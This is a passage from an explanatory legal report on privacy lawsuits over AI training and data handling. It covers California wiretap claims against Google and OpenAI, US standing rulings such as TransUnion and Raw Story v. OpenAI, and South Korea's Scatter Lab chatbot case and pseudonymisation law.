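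Chhabria let the plaintiffs try again, but no later ruling on their claims appears to be public. Kathryn Cahoy, who defended Microsoft, lists the case as a win.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed a parallel suit against Google, *J.L. v. Alphabet*, two weeks later, on 6 June 2024, according to Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al*. Knowing Machines' *J.L. v. Alphabet* reports that the plaintiffs, led by a best-selling author and journalist, alleged that Google had trained its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, on their posts on social media and Google's own platforms. The judge hardly discussed the case itself in her order. She relied on Chhabria's concerns and on the overlap in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims between the two suits, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge grants Google’s motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy* (2025).

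The Google case continues under the same docket number, but as a copyright suit. BFA's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a notice from one of the lead law firms, describes a class of artists and authors whose registered works Google used. The original complaint would have covered someone who had written about an illness on a forum, but the new class excludes them unless they registered the post with the Copyright Office, which hardly anyone does.

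Both judges objected to how the lawyers had written the complaints, and neither held that scraping personal information is lawful. Even with a shorter complaint, the plaintiffs would still have had to identify something private, show that the company had taken it and explain how that had injured them. The Copilot programmers' privacy claims failed because they did not identify anything private.

### Who counts as an eavesdropper?

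Users of a service can base a claim on what the company told them. Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn in January 2025 on behalf of its Premium customers. He alleged that LinkedIn had given their private messages to outside companies to train AI models, despite promising to use their data only to improve its services. The complaint was entirely about training, but no court ruled on the claim. De La Torre dropped the suit nine days after filing it, after LinkedIn said it had no merit, according to Carrier Management (2025).

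Wiretap law offers users a different route. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a communication, but generally allows it if one participant agrees. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967, is stricter:

- Section 631 forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation.
- Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it binds the people taking part as well as outsiders.

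A plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so 10,000 unlawfully recorded calls could cost a company $50 million.

Under section 631, only someone outside a conversation can eavesdrop on it. This is a problem for ChatGPT users suing OpenAI, because OpenAI is the company they are writing to. The *Cousart* lawyers tried to get round it by alleging that Microsoft had intercepted messages to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had intercepted what people typed into Microsoft products. Chhabria did not get as far as considering this argument.

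Section 631 fits better when a person contacts one business and another company's AI handles the call. The second company might be merely a tool the business uses, or it might be a third party listening in.

### What a vendor could do with a call

Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service, which used a Google product called Cloud Contact Center AI. The product can answer callers itself. It can also listen while a human agent talks, transcribe the call live and suggest replies. Ambriz alleged that Google was wiretapping through the product.

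In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first version of his claim for a reason unrelated to AI, but allowed him to amend it (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*). FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not* explains that section 631 exempts telephone companies, such as Verizon, and their agents for certain work on their services.

A revised complaint also covered calls to other businesses, including a home-improvement chain. Google moved to dismiss again, and on 10 February 2025 it lost on every point. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, sets out the arguments:

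- Google said it had merely supplied a tool, like a tape recorder, to its business customers. The judge replied that the plaintiffs had plausibly described Google as an outsider to the calls.
- It said it could train on the calls only with those customers' permission, and had not done so. The judge held that it was enough to allege that Google was capable of using them.
- It said that software had done the listening, and software is not a "person" under the act. The judge treated Google as acting through its software.
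- It said it had not read anything in transit. The judge noted that, as the plaintiffs told it, Google learned what callers said before the business did or at the same moment.
- It said the calls did not involve a telephone or wire line. The judge ruled that a smartphone is a telephone.

The first two points matter most for AI training, and California trial judges disagree about them. Some apply an extension test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which treats a software supplier as part of the business that hired it as long as the supplier does not receive the data for itself. Others apply a capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which treats a supplier as an outsider if it could use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does. The judge in *Ambriz* chose the capability test.

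Under the capability test, training matters even when nobody can prove it happened. Recordings of customer calls are useful for improving speech software, so almost any AI company that handles them has the capability the test requires. The plaintiffs don't have to find their own voices in a training set, which the narrators and broadcasters suing over speech models are struggling to do.

The test may cover too many companies. Nearly every company that stores data for other businesses could misuse it, and we don't normally call a firm an eavesdropper for renting out storage. It also seems unfair to ignore a contract that forbids the supplier to use the recordings. But Google's contracts, as Google described them, didn't rule out training. Verizon could allow it, and the caller had no say in that decision and no way to learn of it. A sensible compromise would be to treat a supplier as part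 of the business only if it has no right to use the calls for itself. That would also encourage suppliers to give up the right.

Judge Susan Illston, who is also hearing the voiceprint case *Delgado v. Meta*, adopted the capability test in August 2025. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that she let claims under sections 631 and 632 proceed against ConverseNow, whose software takes pizza orders. The Chipotle caller's complaint against SoundHound alleges similar facts.

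The meeting notetakers Otter.ai and Granola are harder to classify, because one participant chose to use the software. The company can say the software is just a tool that person uses to take notes. Everyone else in the meeting may see the company as more like an eavesdropper, particularly if it can train on what they said. When a Granola customer opts out of training, a judge applying the capability test might have to decide whether the company is still capable of using the recording.

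None of these rulings found that anyone had broken the law. Google's case was still at the complaint stage more than a year later. MLex's *Second amended US complaint filed in wiretap case against Google* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint in March 2026, apparently in the same litigation, about calls between Californians and Verizon.

### Why the Gemini suit failed at first

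Two Google users made a broader version of the argument. They alleged that Google had once let people choose whether to use Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but later turned it on by default and left users to opt out. They said Gemini "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment details from their messages. They sued under CIPA, the federal Stored Communications Act and California's computer-access law.

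Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Wen, a lawyer at Cahoy's firm, explains that the judge held they had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything of theirs that it had read. They also had not noticed any effect on their services. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes the judge's examples of what they might have seen, such as "targeted advertisements" and "personalized suggestions". The plaintiffs could not ask for an injunction because they could end any future risk by switching the feature off.

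Capability was enough in *Ambriz* but not here because the two judges were answering different questions. According to his complaint, Ambriz had spoken on a call that Google's software was handling, and the dispute was over whether Google counted as an outsider. The Gmail users had not shown that Gemini had accessed any of their emails.

Still, the ruling leaves users in a difficult position. Software that reads an email may leave no sign of it, and only Google has the records. Wise looked for advertisements or suggestions, which meant asking the plaintiffs to use what Google's products later showed them to infer what Google had taken. A careful company could read a lot of email without showing users anything of the kind.

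Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. In the new version, they accuse Google of secretly letting Gemini scan private emails, messages and video chats, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (18 August 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on it.

### Which of the pending suits are about training?

In several of these cases, AI training is only part of the background, though news reports often describe them all as disputes over it. A victory for the plaintiffs in those cases might not affect AI training. The table describes allegations, except where it mentions a ruling or a settlement.

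| Suit | Latest known stage | Is training the complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre AI (Google) | Second amended complaint, March 2026 | Partly: the ability to train is what makes Google an outsider |
| Google Assistant recordings | $68 million settlement; preliminary approval, March 2026 | No: the complaint is about recording and advertising |
| Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet (Google) | Dismissed in July 2026; amended complaint by August | No: the complaint is about access to messages |
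| ChatGPT queries sent to Meta and Google (OpenAI) | Motion to dismiss, August 2026 | No: the complaint is about disclosure |
| Human review of ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI) | Filed in September 2026 | Background: reviewers read chats to improve models |
| Children's ChatGPT data (OpenAI) | Filed in October 2026 | Yes, together with collection |
| Smart glasses (Meta) | Expanded to include bystanders | Yes, together with recording |

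#### Recordings by mistake

The Google Assistant case is the furthest along. Users alleged that the assistant started recording when nobody had said "Hey Google" and that Google used the recordings to target advertisements (Fisher, 2026, *Why Google’s Eavesdropping Settlement Should Worry CX Leaders*). Google denied the allegations and settled before the judge heard its motion for summary judgment. A judge gave the deal preliminary approval in March (Mealey's, 2026, *$68M Settlement For Google Assistant Eavesdropping Claims Gets Preliminary OK*). That allows notice to go out to class members, who can then object before the judge makes a final decision.

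A complaint about an accidental recording is simpler than one about AI training. People can easily understand that a device listened when it should not have, and the speaker clearly did not agree to it.

#### Queries passed to advertisers

In the disclosure suit, the alleged listeners are Meta and Google. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user, Saje Lim, accused OpenAI in May of building the two companies' technology into its website, so that they received users' questions. VPN Central's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing* describes the same accusation in *Couture v. OpenAI*. The plaintiffs' theory addresses the rule about participants, because OpenAI may be a party to the conversation but an advertising company whose code runs on the page is not.

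In August, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff, in the Southern District of California, to dismiss a privacy suit. It argued that the user had consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy that say prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A similar suit against the AI search company Perplexity, along with Meta and Google, ended without a ruling when the plaintiff's lawyers withdrew it on 1 May, a month after filing it, PPC Land (2026) reports.

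California's legislature may make some of these cases harder to bring. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* describes a bill that would leave certain claims over online tracking to the state attorney general. The bill concerns CIPA's section on devices that log who contacts whom, so it would not end wiretap claims over the contents of a chat.

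#### People who read the chats

On 14 September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. The readers are hundreds of outside contractors, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The conversations are anonymised first, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible. Removing a name does little to protect someone who has described their job, town and divorce.

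The two users who sued that month accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how private their conversations are. Their complaint would be much the same if the contractors were reading chats to check for fraud. But developers rely on such human judgements to evaluate and improve their models, so an order to stop the reviews, or to ask permission first, could affect training more than some suits over training itself.

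#### Children and bystanders

The children's case does challenge training directly. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of taking "highly sensitive and valuable data" from millions of young users without valid consent and training its language models on it. OpenAI's best defence, that users agreed to its terms, may be weaker here because the law often lets minors out of contracts that would usually bind adults. The company could reply that it did not know which users were children, or that it had a parent's permission.

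Training is also central to the suit over private videos from Meta's smart glasses, which dozens of consumers have now joined, according to Law360. The owners accepted Meta's terms when they set up the glasses, so Meta can argue about what those terms allowed, but it can't make that argument against bystanders.

The bystanders may have more trouble proving that they belong in the case. Someone filmed by a stranger on a train probably doesn't know it happened, and could not say which video they were in or whether Meta kept it. A judge who took the same approach as Wise would want to know both.

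## How have collective suits fared outside the United States?

On 12 June 2025, South Korea's Seoul Eastern District Court ordered the start-up Scatter Lab to compensate people whose private messages it had used to build a chatbot without their clear consent. The awards were small and covered only people who had joined the suit, and Scatter Lab has appealed. The American chatbot suits have not reached the question of whether people are owed compensation for such use.

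### A chatbot built from private messages

Scatter Lab ran two relationship-advice apps, Science of Love and Text At, which analysed conversations that users submitted from the messaging app KakaoTalk. In December 2020 the company launched a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student called Lee Luda, which many English reports spell "Iruda". Within a month it had more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, and most were teenagers.

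The company trained its model on about 9.4 billion sentences from the old conversations of some 600,000 app users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. It also copied about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the software replied with one of those sentences.

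Luda was designed to reply with real messages, so unlike Copilot, it could reveal a secret without memorising it. Any personal detail left in the database could reach a stranger. Choi reports in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that users soon complained that real names and bank account numbers had been exposed. Phone numbers and addresses also appeared in Luda's conversations.

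The person who installed Science of Love had agreed to something, however vague, but the boyfriend or girlfriend they were messaging may never have heard of Scatter Lab.

The company said there was nothing to leak. According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company described the database as separate sentences with no identifying data and said the model had learned only patterns of conversation, stored as numbers. The claim about the model is at least defensible, but the response database held ordinary text, and separating a sentence from its conversation doesn't remove a phone number from it.

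### Why the users wanted the database kept

On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy Luda's database and the model once the official investigations were over. A week later, a group preparing to sue asked a court to preserve the database as evidence, along with the full collection of KakaoTalk conversations from which the company had drawn it. They feared they could not prove their losses if the company destroyed or damaged this evidence, according to Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

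They had good reason to worry, because Scatter Lab's database was probably the best record of whose messages had gone into Luda. Without it, the plaintiffs might have had as little proof as the American narrators suing over speech models.

Preserving the evidence also meant keeping intimate messages longer, perhaps in the hands of the company accused of misusing them. Having someone other than the developer hold a sealed copy can reduce the risk.

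### The regulator's fine

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission acted long before the court did. On 28 April 2021 it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on the company for eight violations of the country's privacy law and ordered it to correct its practices. This was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

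The main issue was consent. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes for collecting data, and users accepted the policy by logging in. The commission decided that nobody reading that phrase could have foreseen that their messages would be used to build and run a chatbot, so Scatter Lab had used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them. Civic groups had objected more broadly, The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2021. They argued that the law requires separate consent for each item, so logging in could not count as agreement to everything at once.

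The commission also found that Scatter Lab had:

- collected data from children under 14 without a parent's or guardian's consent
- processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent
- kept the data of people who had closed their accounts, and failed to delete or separate the data of people who had been inactive for more than a year
- published 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences with its AI models on GitHub, including 22 first names and 34 locations.

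The GitHub files had been public for more than a year. According to The Asia Business Daily, Scatter Lab admitted that they contained samples from internal tests and said its software for automatically removing real names had missed some.

The penalties came to 172 won, or about 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, which is probably less than it would have cost to ask each user properly for permission. The commission may have been lenient because the law was unclear. Its chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, said that even experts had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than ever.

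### Why consent failed again in court

Four years later the court agreed with the regulator about consent. It found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent to use the conversations, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Scatter Lab also argued that it hadn't needed consent. Korean law lets a company process pseudonymised data without consent for certain purposes. Pseudonymised data have had identifying details removed or replaced, so that nobody can tell whom the data describe without additional information. *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information*, an English text of the relevant section of the statute, lists these purposes as statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The company therefore had to show both that it had pseudonymised the messages well enough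 and that training its chatbot was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments.

The first rejection was predictable because the regulator had found names and addresses in the training data. Chats are also unusually hard to pseudonymise. A hospital can delete the column of patients' names from a spreadsheet, but people in chats mention names, nicknames and workplaces mid-sentence, where an automatic filter can easily miss them. Even if a filter removed every name, other details could still identify someone, such as a reference to the only dentist in a small town.

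The second rejection matters more to other developers because a company can buy better filters but can't easily turn a commercial chatbot into a research project. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim told companies in its note on the regulator's decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), that the law allowed them to pseudonymise data to develop new services. That advice looks less safe after the Luda judgment. A higher court could avoid the issue, though, by ruling only that Scatter Lab had left too many personal details in the messages.

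### What the money was for

The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, or roughly $73 to $290, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Korean courts have paid the victims of hackers similar amounts:

| Case | What happened | Award per person |
|---|---|---|
| Luda | The developer used private messages to build a chatbot | 100,000 to 400,000 won |
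| Interpark, an online retailer | Hackers took the data of more than 10 million members | 100,000 won |
| Yeogi Eottae, an app for booking accommodation | Hackers took reservation details | 50,000 to 400,000 won |

The 2,400 Interpark members who sued had asked for 300,000 won each, Han reports in *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"*. In the accommodation case, the amounts depended on how badly the leak had affected each person, and 12 people who could not prove their losses got nothing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Recognizes 'Yogiotte' Liability for Damages Over Customer Data Leak*.

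Scatter Lab's conduct seems worse than that of a company with poor security, because it chose to build a product from the messages. But compensation depends on what the victim suffered, and someone whose private messages reached strangers may be equally distressed whether a hacker or a chatbot was responsible.

It is unclear how much of the award was for ingestion harm, meaning harm from the training itself. Hogan Lovells' summary focuses on the use of the messages without consent, which would make the training unlawful whether or not Luda repeated anyone's address. Lee describes the case as a data breach case, which suggests that the exposure of personal details also mattered. Because Luda's developer had both trained on the messages and exposed personal details, the judgment doesn't show what someone would receive if a company trained on their messages but never revealed them.

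Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. No decision on the appeal appears to have become public.

### Three hundred plaintiffs out of 600,000 users

The Luda case covered only people who signed up, although English-language reports call it a class action. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people had signed up through a website for joint lawsuits, and their law firm had closed the first round of applications. They were about one in every 2,100 of the users whose conversations Scatter Lab had taken.

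Koreans commonly sue over personal data in groups that law firms recruit. More than ten suits are under way against the telephone company SK Telecom, including one by 242 people and another by 202, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaks Spark Wave of Lawsuits*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports growing calls to introduce class actions for large data breaches.

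A company might pay far more if a suit covers all its users than if it covers only those who volunteer to join. The table applies the lowest and highest Luda awards to the people who had signed up in January 2021 and to all the users.

| People compensated | At 100,000 won each | At 400,000 won each |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 28.6 million won | 114.4 million won |
| 600,000 | 60 billion won | 240 billion won |

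If all 286 original applicants had stayed in the case and received the maximum award, their damages would have been slightly more than the regulator's fine of 103.3 million won. The real total was probably lower, because awards varied and some applicants may have dropped out or lost. The fine and damages together were probably not much more than 200 million won, which is less than 400 won per user. Compensating every user at even the lowest award would have cost about 580 times as much as the fine, perhaps enough to bankrupt a start-up.

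One advantage of joined suits is that everyone who takes part has chosen to, so the lawyers can't sign away the rights of people who have never heard of the case. The Clearview lawyers replaced clients who rejected a deal, and a Korean firm would find that harder to do.

For a privacy violation on this scale, though, the drawbacks seem greater. Each person has to learn about the case, find the right website and decide that $73 is worth the trouble. Most people won't, so a developer can expect to keep most of what it gained.

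### A fee for the use of data

Claimants can also seek damages on a basis other than distress. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* describes a competition case, apparently in the United Kingdom, in which millions of Facebook users are seeking "user damages" for the use of their personal data. These damages are usually based on what the defendant would reasonably have paid for permission. Meta tried to have that part of the claim removed but lost its appeal.

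The approach helps people who can't show distress or financial loss. If someone borrows a car without asking and returns it undamaged, the owner can still fairly ask for a rental fee. If a fair fee for using one person's KakaoTalk conversations were 10,000 won (about $7), Scatter Lab would have owed its 600,000 users 6 billion won, 58 times the fine, even if Luda had never revealed any names.

The fee is hard to set. People rarely sell their messages to AI developers, so there is little evidence of what they would charge, and a developer will say that one person's chats add almost nothing to a model trained on billions of sentences. The Facebook case is about competition law rather than training, and its users have so far won only the chance to ask for this kind of payment.

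### Can people refuse in advance?

The Luda users sued after their data had been used, but five customers of a South Korean mobile phone company tried to prevent the reuse of theirs. In October 2020 one of them told the company to stop pseudonymising their personal data for research, statistics or archiving. The company refused, and the five sued in February 2021.

The plaintiffs won in the Seoul High Court, but the Supreme Court of Korea's *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025) overturned that ruling on 18 July 2025, five weeks after the Luda judgment, and sent the case back. Together, the two decisions give companies a strong reason to pseudonymise data carefully. A company that does so for a permitted purpose needs no consent, and its customers may have no way to object. It may have to pay damages if it pseudonymises the data badly, as Scatter Lab did.

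Open Net, a Korean group that campaigns for internet users' rights, condemned the Supreme Court's decision. Korean law removes people's rights over data once a company has pseudonymised it, but Open Net pointed out that these customers had objected while the data still identified them, so in its view the exception didn't apply yet. The argument is persuasive because a company that has removed the names may be unable to tell which records belong to the person who objects, so the request is only practical beforehand. The best reply is that many withdrawals would skew researchers' data, although that would justify refusing some requests, not all.

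### How other countries treat the reuse of data

In South Korea, pseudonymising data can itself make it lawful to reuse them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, pseudonymisation is mostly a safeguard, and developers still need a separate legal basis for training, according to *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers can ask for consent or argue that they have a legitimate interest in using the data. Open Net adds that the GDPR limits people's rights over research data only where exercising them would hamper the research.

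*Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the Korean legislation institute KLRI, finds that the GDPR does not make clear when developers can rely on "legitimate interest" for AI training. This gives neither side much certainty, and a developer might not learn that it has broken the law until someone sues.

The EU's AI Act contains a clearer but very narrow permission. It allows a developer to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only in a "sandbox", a testing programme under official supervision. According to the KLRI study, it is practically impossible to build a general-purpose system that way, partly because the developer would have to keep checking whether the original collection was lawful.

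Singapore's law is more permissive toward developers. A company there can use personal data without consent to improve its existing products, and a separate research exception covers some commercial work. Neither applies if anonymous or pseudonymised data would be good enough, or if the use might infringe people's rights. Scatter Lab would have had difficulty relying on the first exception because Luda was a new product, and on either exception because Luda's replies exposed personal details.

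In July 2024 South Korea's regulator said in a guide that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train on publicly available personal information, provided that their interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned. A forum post might qualify, but a couple's private messages would be much harder to justify because neither person published them.

### Bills that could remove the consent argument

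Members of South Korea's National Assembly have proposed going further. The KLRI study, which appeared in December 2025, describes bills by Min Byung-deok, Koh Dong-jin and others that would let AI developers reuse personal data in their original form without asking for consent again. A developer would first need approval from the Personal Information Protection Commission, and would have to meet several conditions:

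- It must have collected the data lawfully in the first place.
- Anonymous or pseudonymised data would make the system difficult to develop.
- It must keep the data in a specially protected environment.
- The project must serve a public or social interest, with very little risk of unfair harm to the people concerned.

Supporters of the bills say that Korean developers will fall behind foreign competitors if they have to rely on consent. Removing every personal detail from billions of sentences is also difficult, and an expert body can examine a project more closely than a user clicking "agree" can. But the people whose messages are used would have no say, and the commission would approve projects before anyone knew what the finished models might reveal.

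Such a law would not have protected Scatter Lab, which never sought approval and had collected some of its data unlawfully, including data from children. It could protect a developer whose plans the commission had approved. Users who sued that developer would have trouble arguing that training without consent was illegal, and would have to show that it had broken the commission's conditions or that its chatbot had revealed something about them.

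## Do courts treat the taking of data differently from what a model reveals?

US federal courts usually treat the taking of data differently from what a model reveals, whereas the Korean court that ruled on Luda could compensate people without separating the training from the exposure of their messages. A plaintiff in a US federal court must first show a concrete injury, and judges find one much more readily when private information has reached somebody else. The main exceptions are some statutes that forbid collecting data without consent, and copyright law, which forbids much unauthorised copying. On 4 December 2026 the copyright exception helped two news publishers revive a suit over how OpenAI prepared its training data.

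### False files that nobody saw

The leading case on standing concerns TransUnion, a credit agency that sold businesses software for checking customers against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. In 2011 a car dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because of an alert on his credit report, so his wife bought it in her own name.

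Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people whose files falsely flagged them as possible terrorists, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,300. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the class could not sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 members to potential creditors, and they could sue because telling a business that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because no outside business had received their alerts during the period in dispute. The majority compared their position to that of someone defamed in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

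An appeals court had already cut the awards to about $4,921 each, or $40.3 million in total. At that rate, the 1,853 people with standing would share $9.1 million.

The test is whether an injury has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical and financial losses qualify easily. Damage to a reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into someone's private affairs) can also qualify. Congress can let people sue when a law is broken, but they still need an injury of this kind, because "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". Hua (2026) warns in *How Close Is Close Enough* that the test may block claims under data privacy statutes, which often create new kinds of injury.

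Under the ruling, a substantial and imminent risk of a future leak can also justify an injunction, but the risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages. Every member of a class needs standing to collect damages, which creates a dilemma for lawyers suing AI developers. Everyone whose messages went into a training set has the same complaint about their use, but a judge may see no injury in it. If a chatbot reveals someone's address, that person has plainly been injured, but perhaps nobody else in the class has.

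### Hospital records without names

A federal appeals court has applied this test to training on personal data. In 2017 the University of Chicago and Google began a project to predict patients' future medical needs. The university gave Google several years of patient records to train the software, after removing names and other direct identifiers but keeping the dates, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the university's hospital in June 2015, brought a proposed class action.

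The Seventh Circuit ruled in July 2023 that he lacked standing. Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), a case summary, sets out how each of his theories failed:

- Dinerstein said sharing the records invaded his privacy. The court saw no concrete injury in sharing anonymised records.
- He said the university had broken a written promise of confidentiality. The court replied that a broken promise is not enough without some further harm.
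- He said he had overpaid for care that was supposed to include confidentiality, and that the university had profited from his records. The court found no money that he had actually lost, and would not treat someone else's gain as his injury.
- He said Google could identify him by combining the hospital's dates with location data from phone apps. The court called this speculative, since Google had agreed not to identify patients and had not tried to.

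The answer on contracts is the least convincing, because courts have long let people sue over broken promises and awarded a token sum to those who lost nothing. This injury therefore has the basis in tradition that *TransUnion* requires. *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* (Crisham, 2024) discusses the ruling, and its title compares standing law to a comic-strip game whose rules change during play.

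Whether a company's ability to identify someone matters depends largely on the law the plaintiff sues under. In the voiceprint case *Delgado v. Meta*, the judge held that the Illinois biometric act applies if a company could identify the speaker, whether or not it ever does. Dinerstein had no such statute to rely on, and Google's ability to identify him did little to help his case.

### When secret collection is enough

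A plaintiff does not always have to show that a model leaked their data, because the tort of intrusion upon seclusion has never required disclosure. A landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom has wronged the tenant even if nobody else sees the film. It is harder to decide which kinds of data collection are similar enough to count as intrusion.

In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Popa complained that software had recorded her interactions with a website. The Ninth Circuit found that she had not explained how this ordinary tracking resembled the highly offensive intrusions that courts had traditionally punished.

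Google's users did better in *Chasom Brown et al. v. Google*, a class action accusing the company of secretly collecting data while people browsed in "private browsing mode". According to an extract published by Severson & Werson, Google argued that there was no concrete harm because it did not link the data to users' profiles. But the judge refused to end the case before trial. The two rulings are compatible if the test is whether the person had reason to expect privacy. Someone who confides in a chatbot after the company promises confidentiality would then have a better claim than someone who wrote the same thing on a public forum.

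Plaintiffs have also tried to establish standing on financial grounds. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users sue over tracking on the theory that the company had profited unjustly, even if they had lost nothing themselves. Dinerstein's lawyers relied on that decision, according to *Health Care Privacy Lawsuit Tees Up Next Standing Battleground in Privacy Cases* (2020). But a later ruling from the Northern District of California treated the Ninth Circuit's analysis of standing as superseded by *TransUnion*. The plaintiffs in that later case alleged a more conventional loss, because they had bought products that they said they would have avoided had they known about the tracking.

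In *Hubbard v. Google* (2025), people who watched YouTube as children allege that Google reduced the value of their data by collecting it. They say they can no longer get the full price for data that a company has already taken and analysed. This argument would suit training data well, but plaintiffs would need evidence of a buyer. People still have their viewing history after a company copies it, and few have ever been offered money for it.

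### Articles without their authors' names

The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had copied thousands of their articles into three training sets and removed the titles, authors' names and copyright information. Like the Copilot programmers, they relied on section 1202(b), which bans removing copyright management information (CMI). They did not allege that ChatGPT had given anyone a particular article without its author's name.

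In *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024), Judge Colleen McMahon of the Southern District of New York dismissed the publishers' case. She held that removing a name from an article injures nobody unless the altered article reaches someone. OpenAI conceded that reproducing articles without credit would resemble traditional wrongs, such as passing off another person's work as one's own. But McMahon thought the chance that ChatGPT would plagiarise one of these articles was "remote", because it drew on so much material. She concluded that the publishers' real objection was that OpenAI used their work without paying, which section 1202(b) does not address.

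Other judges at the same court disagreed. Two weeks later, one let *The Intercept*, another news site, pursue a claim that OpenAI had removed its CMI (Loeb & Loeb, *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*, 2025). In an April 2025 opinion, the Southern District of New York (2025) also found that news organisations had standing to bring such claims. According to Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025), the outcome depended on how each judge described the harm. It seemed technical when described as a missing label, but unauthorised use of someone's work resembled copyright infringement, which courts have punished for centuries.

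The publishers appealed in July 2025, and the Second Circuit heard oral argument in March 2026. Judges Richard Wesley and Dennis Jacobs both asked OpenAI's lawyer sceptical questions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026). On 4 December the court revived the case two to one, with Jacobs dissenting. Wesley wrote that the publishers had plausibly described an injury because OpenAI's alleged method of removing the information involved making unauthorised copies of the articles. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, says the method is text extraction, which pulls an article's words out of a web page.

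Jacobs objected that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the names in place, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. This is a good objection, because any harm would come mostly from the copying, and it is close to McMahon's point about unpaid use. The majority's answer works only if removing the information and copying the article are a single act, as the publishers allege.

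The ruling lets the publishers amend their complaint and does not find that OpenAI broke the law. The judges left "for another day" whether removing the information is an injury by itself. The ruling makes it easier for copyright owners to sue over the preparation of training data without waiting for a chatbot to repeat their work. Its reasoning does little to help people whose medical history or home address appears in someone else's article, because they own no copyright in those facts.

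### What a plaintiff has to show

The table compares five kinds of claim at each stage. In federal court, a plaintiff also needs a concrete injury in every case.

| Claim | Collection | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric privacy (BIPA) | The company obtained a faceprint or voiceprint without notice and written consent | Training created or used measurements that could identify the person; untested in court | Someone received the person's faceprint or voiceprint; not needed if the collection was unlawful |
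| Wiretapping | An outsider captured a message, or someone recorded a confidential conversation, without the required consent | Not needed, though a company's ability to train on calls can make it an outsider | Not needed, though output may help to prove the capture |
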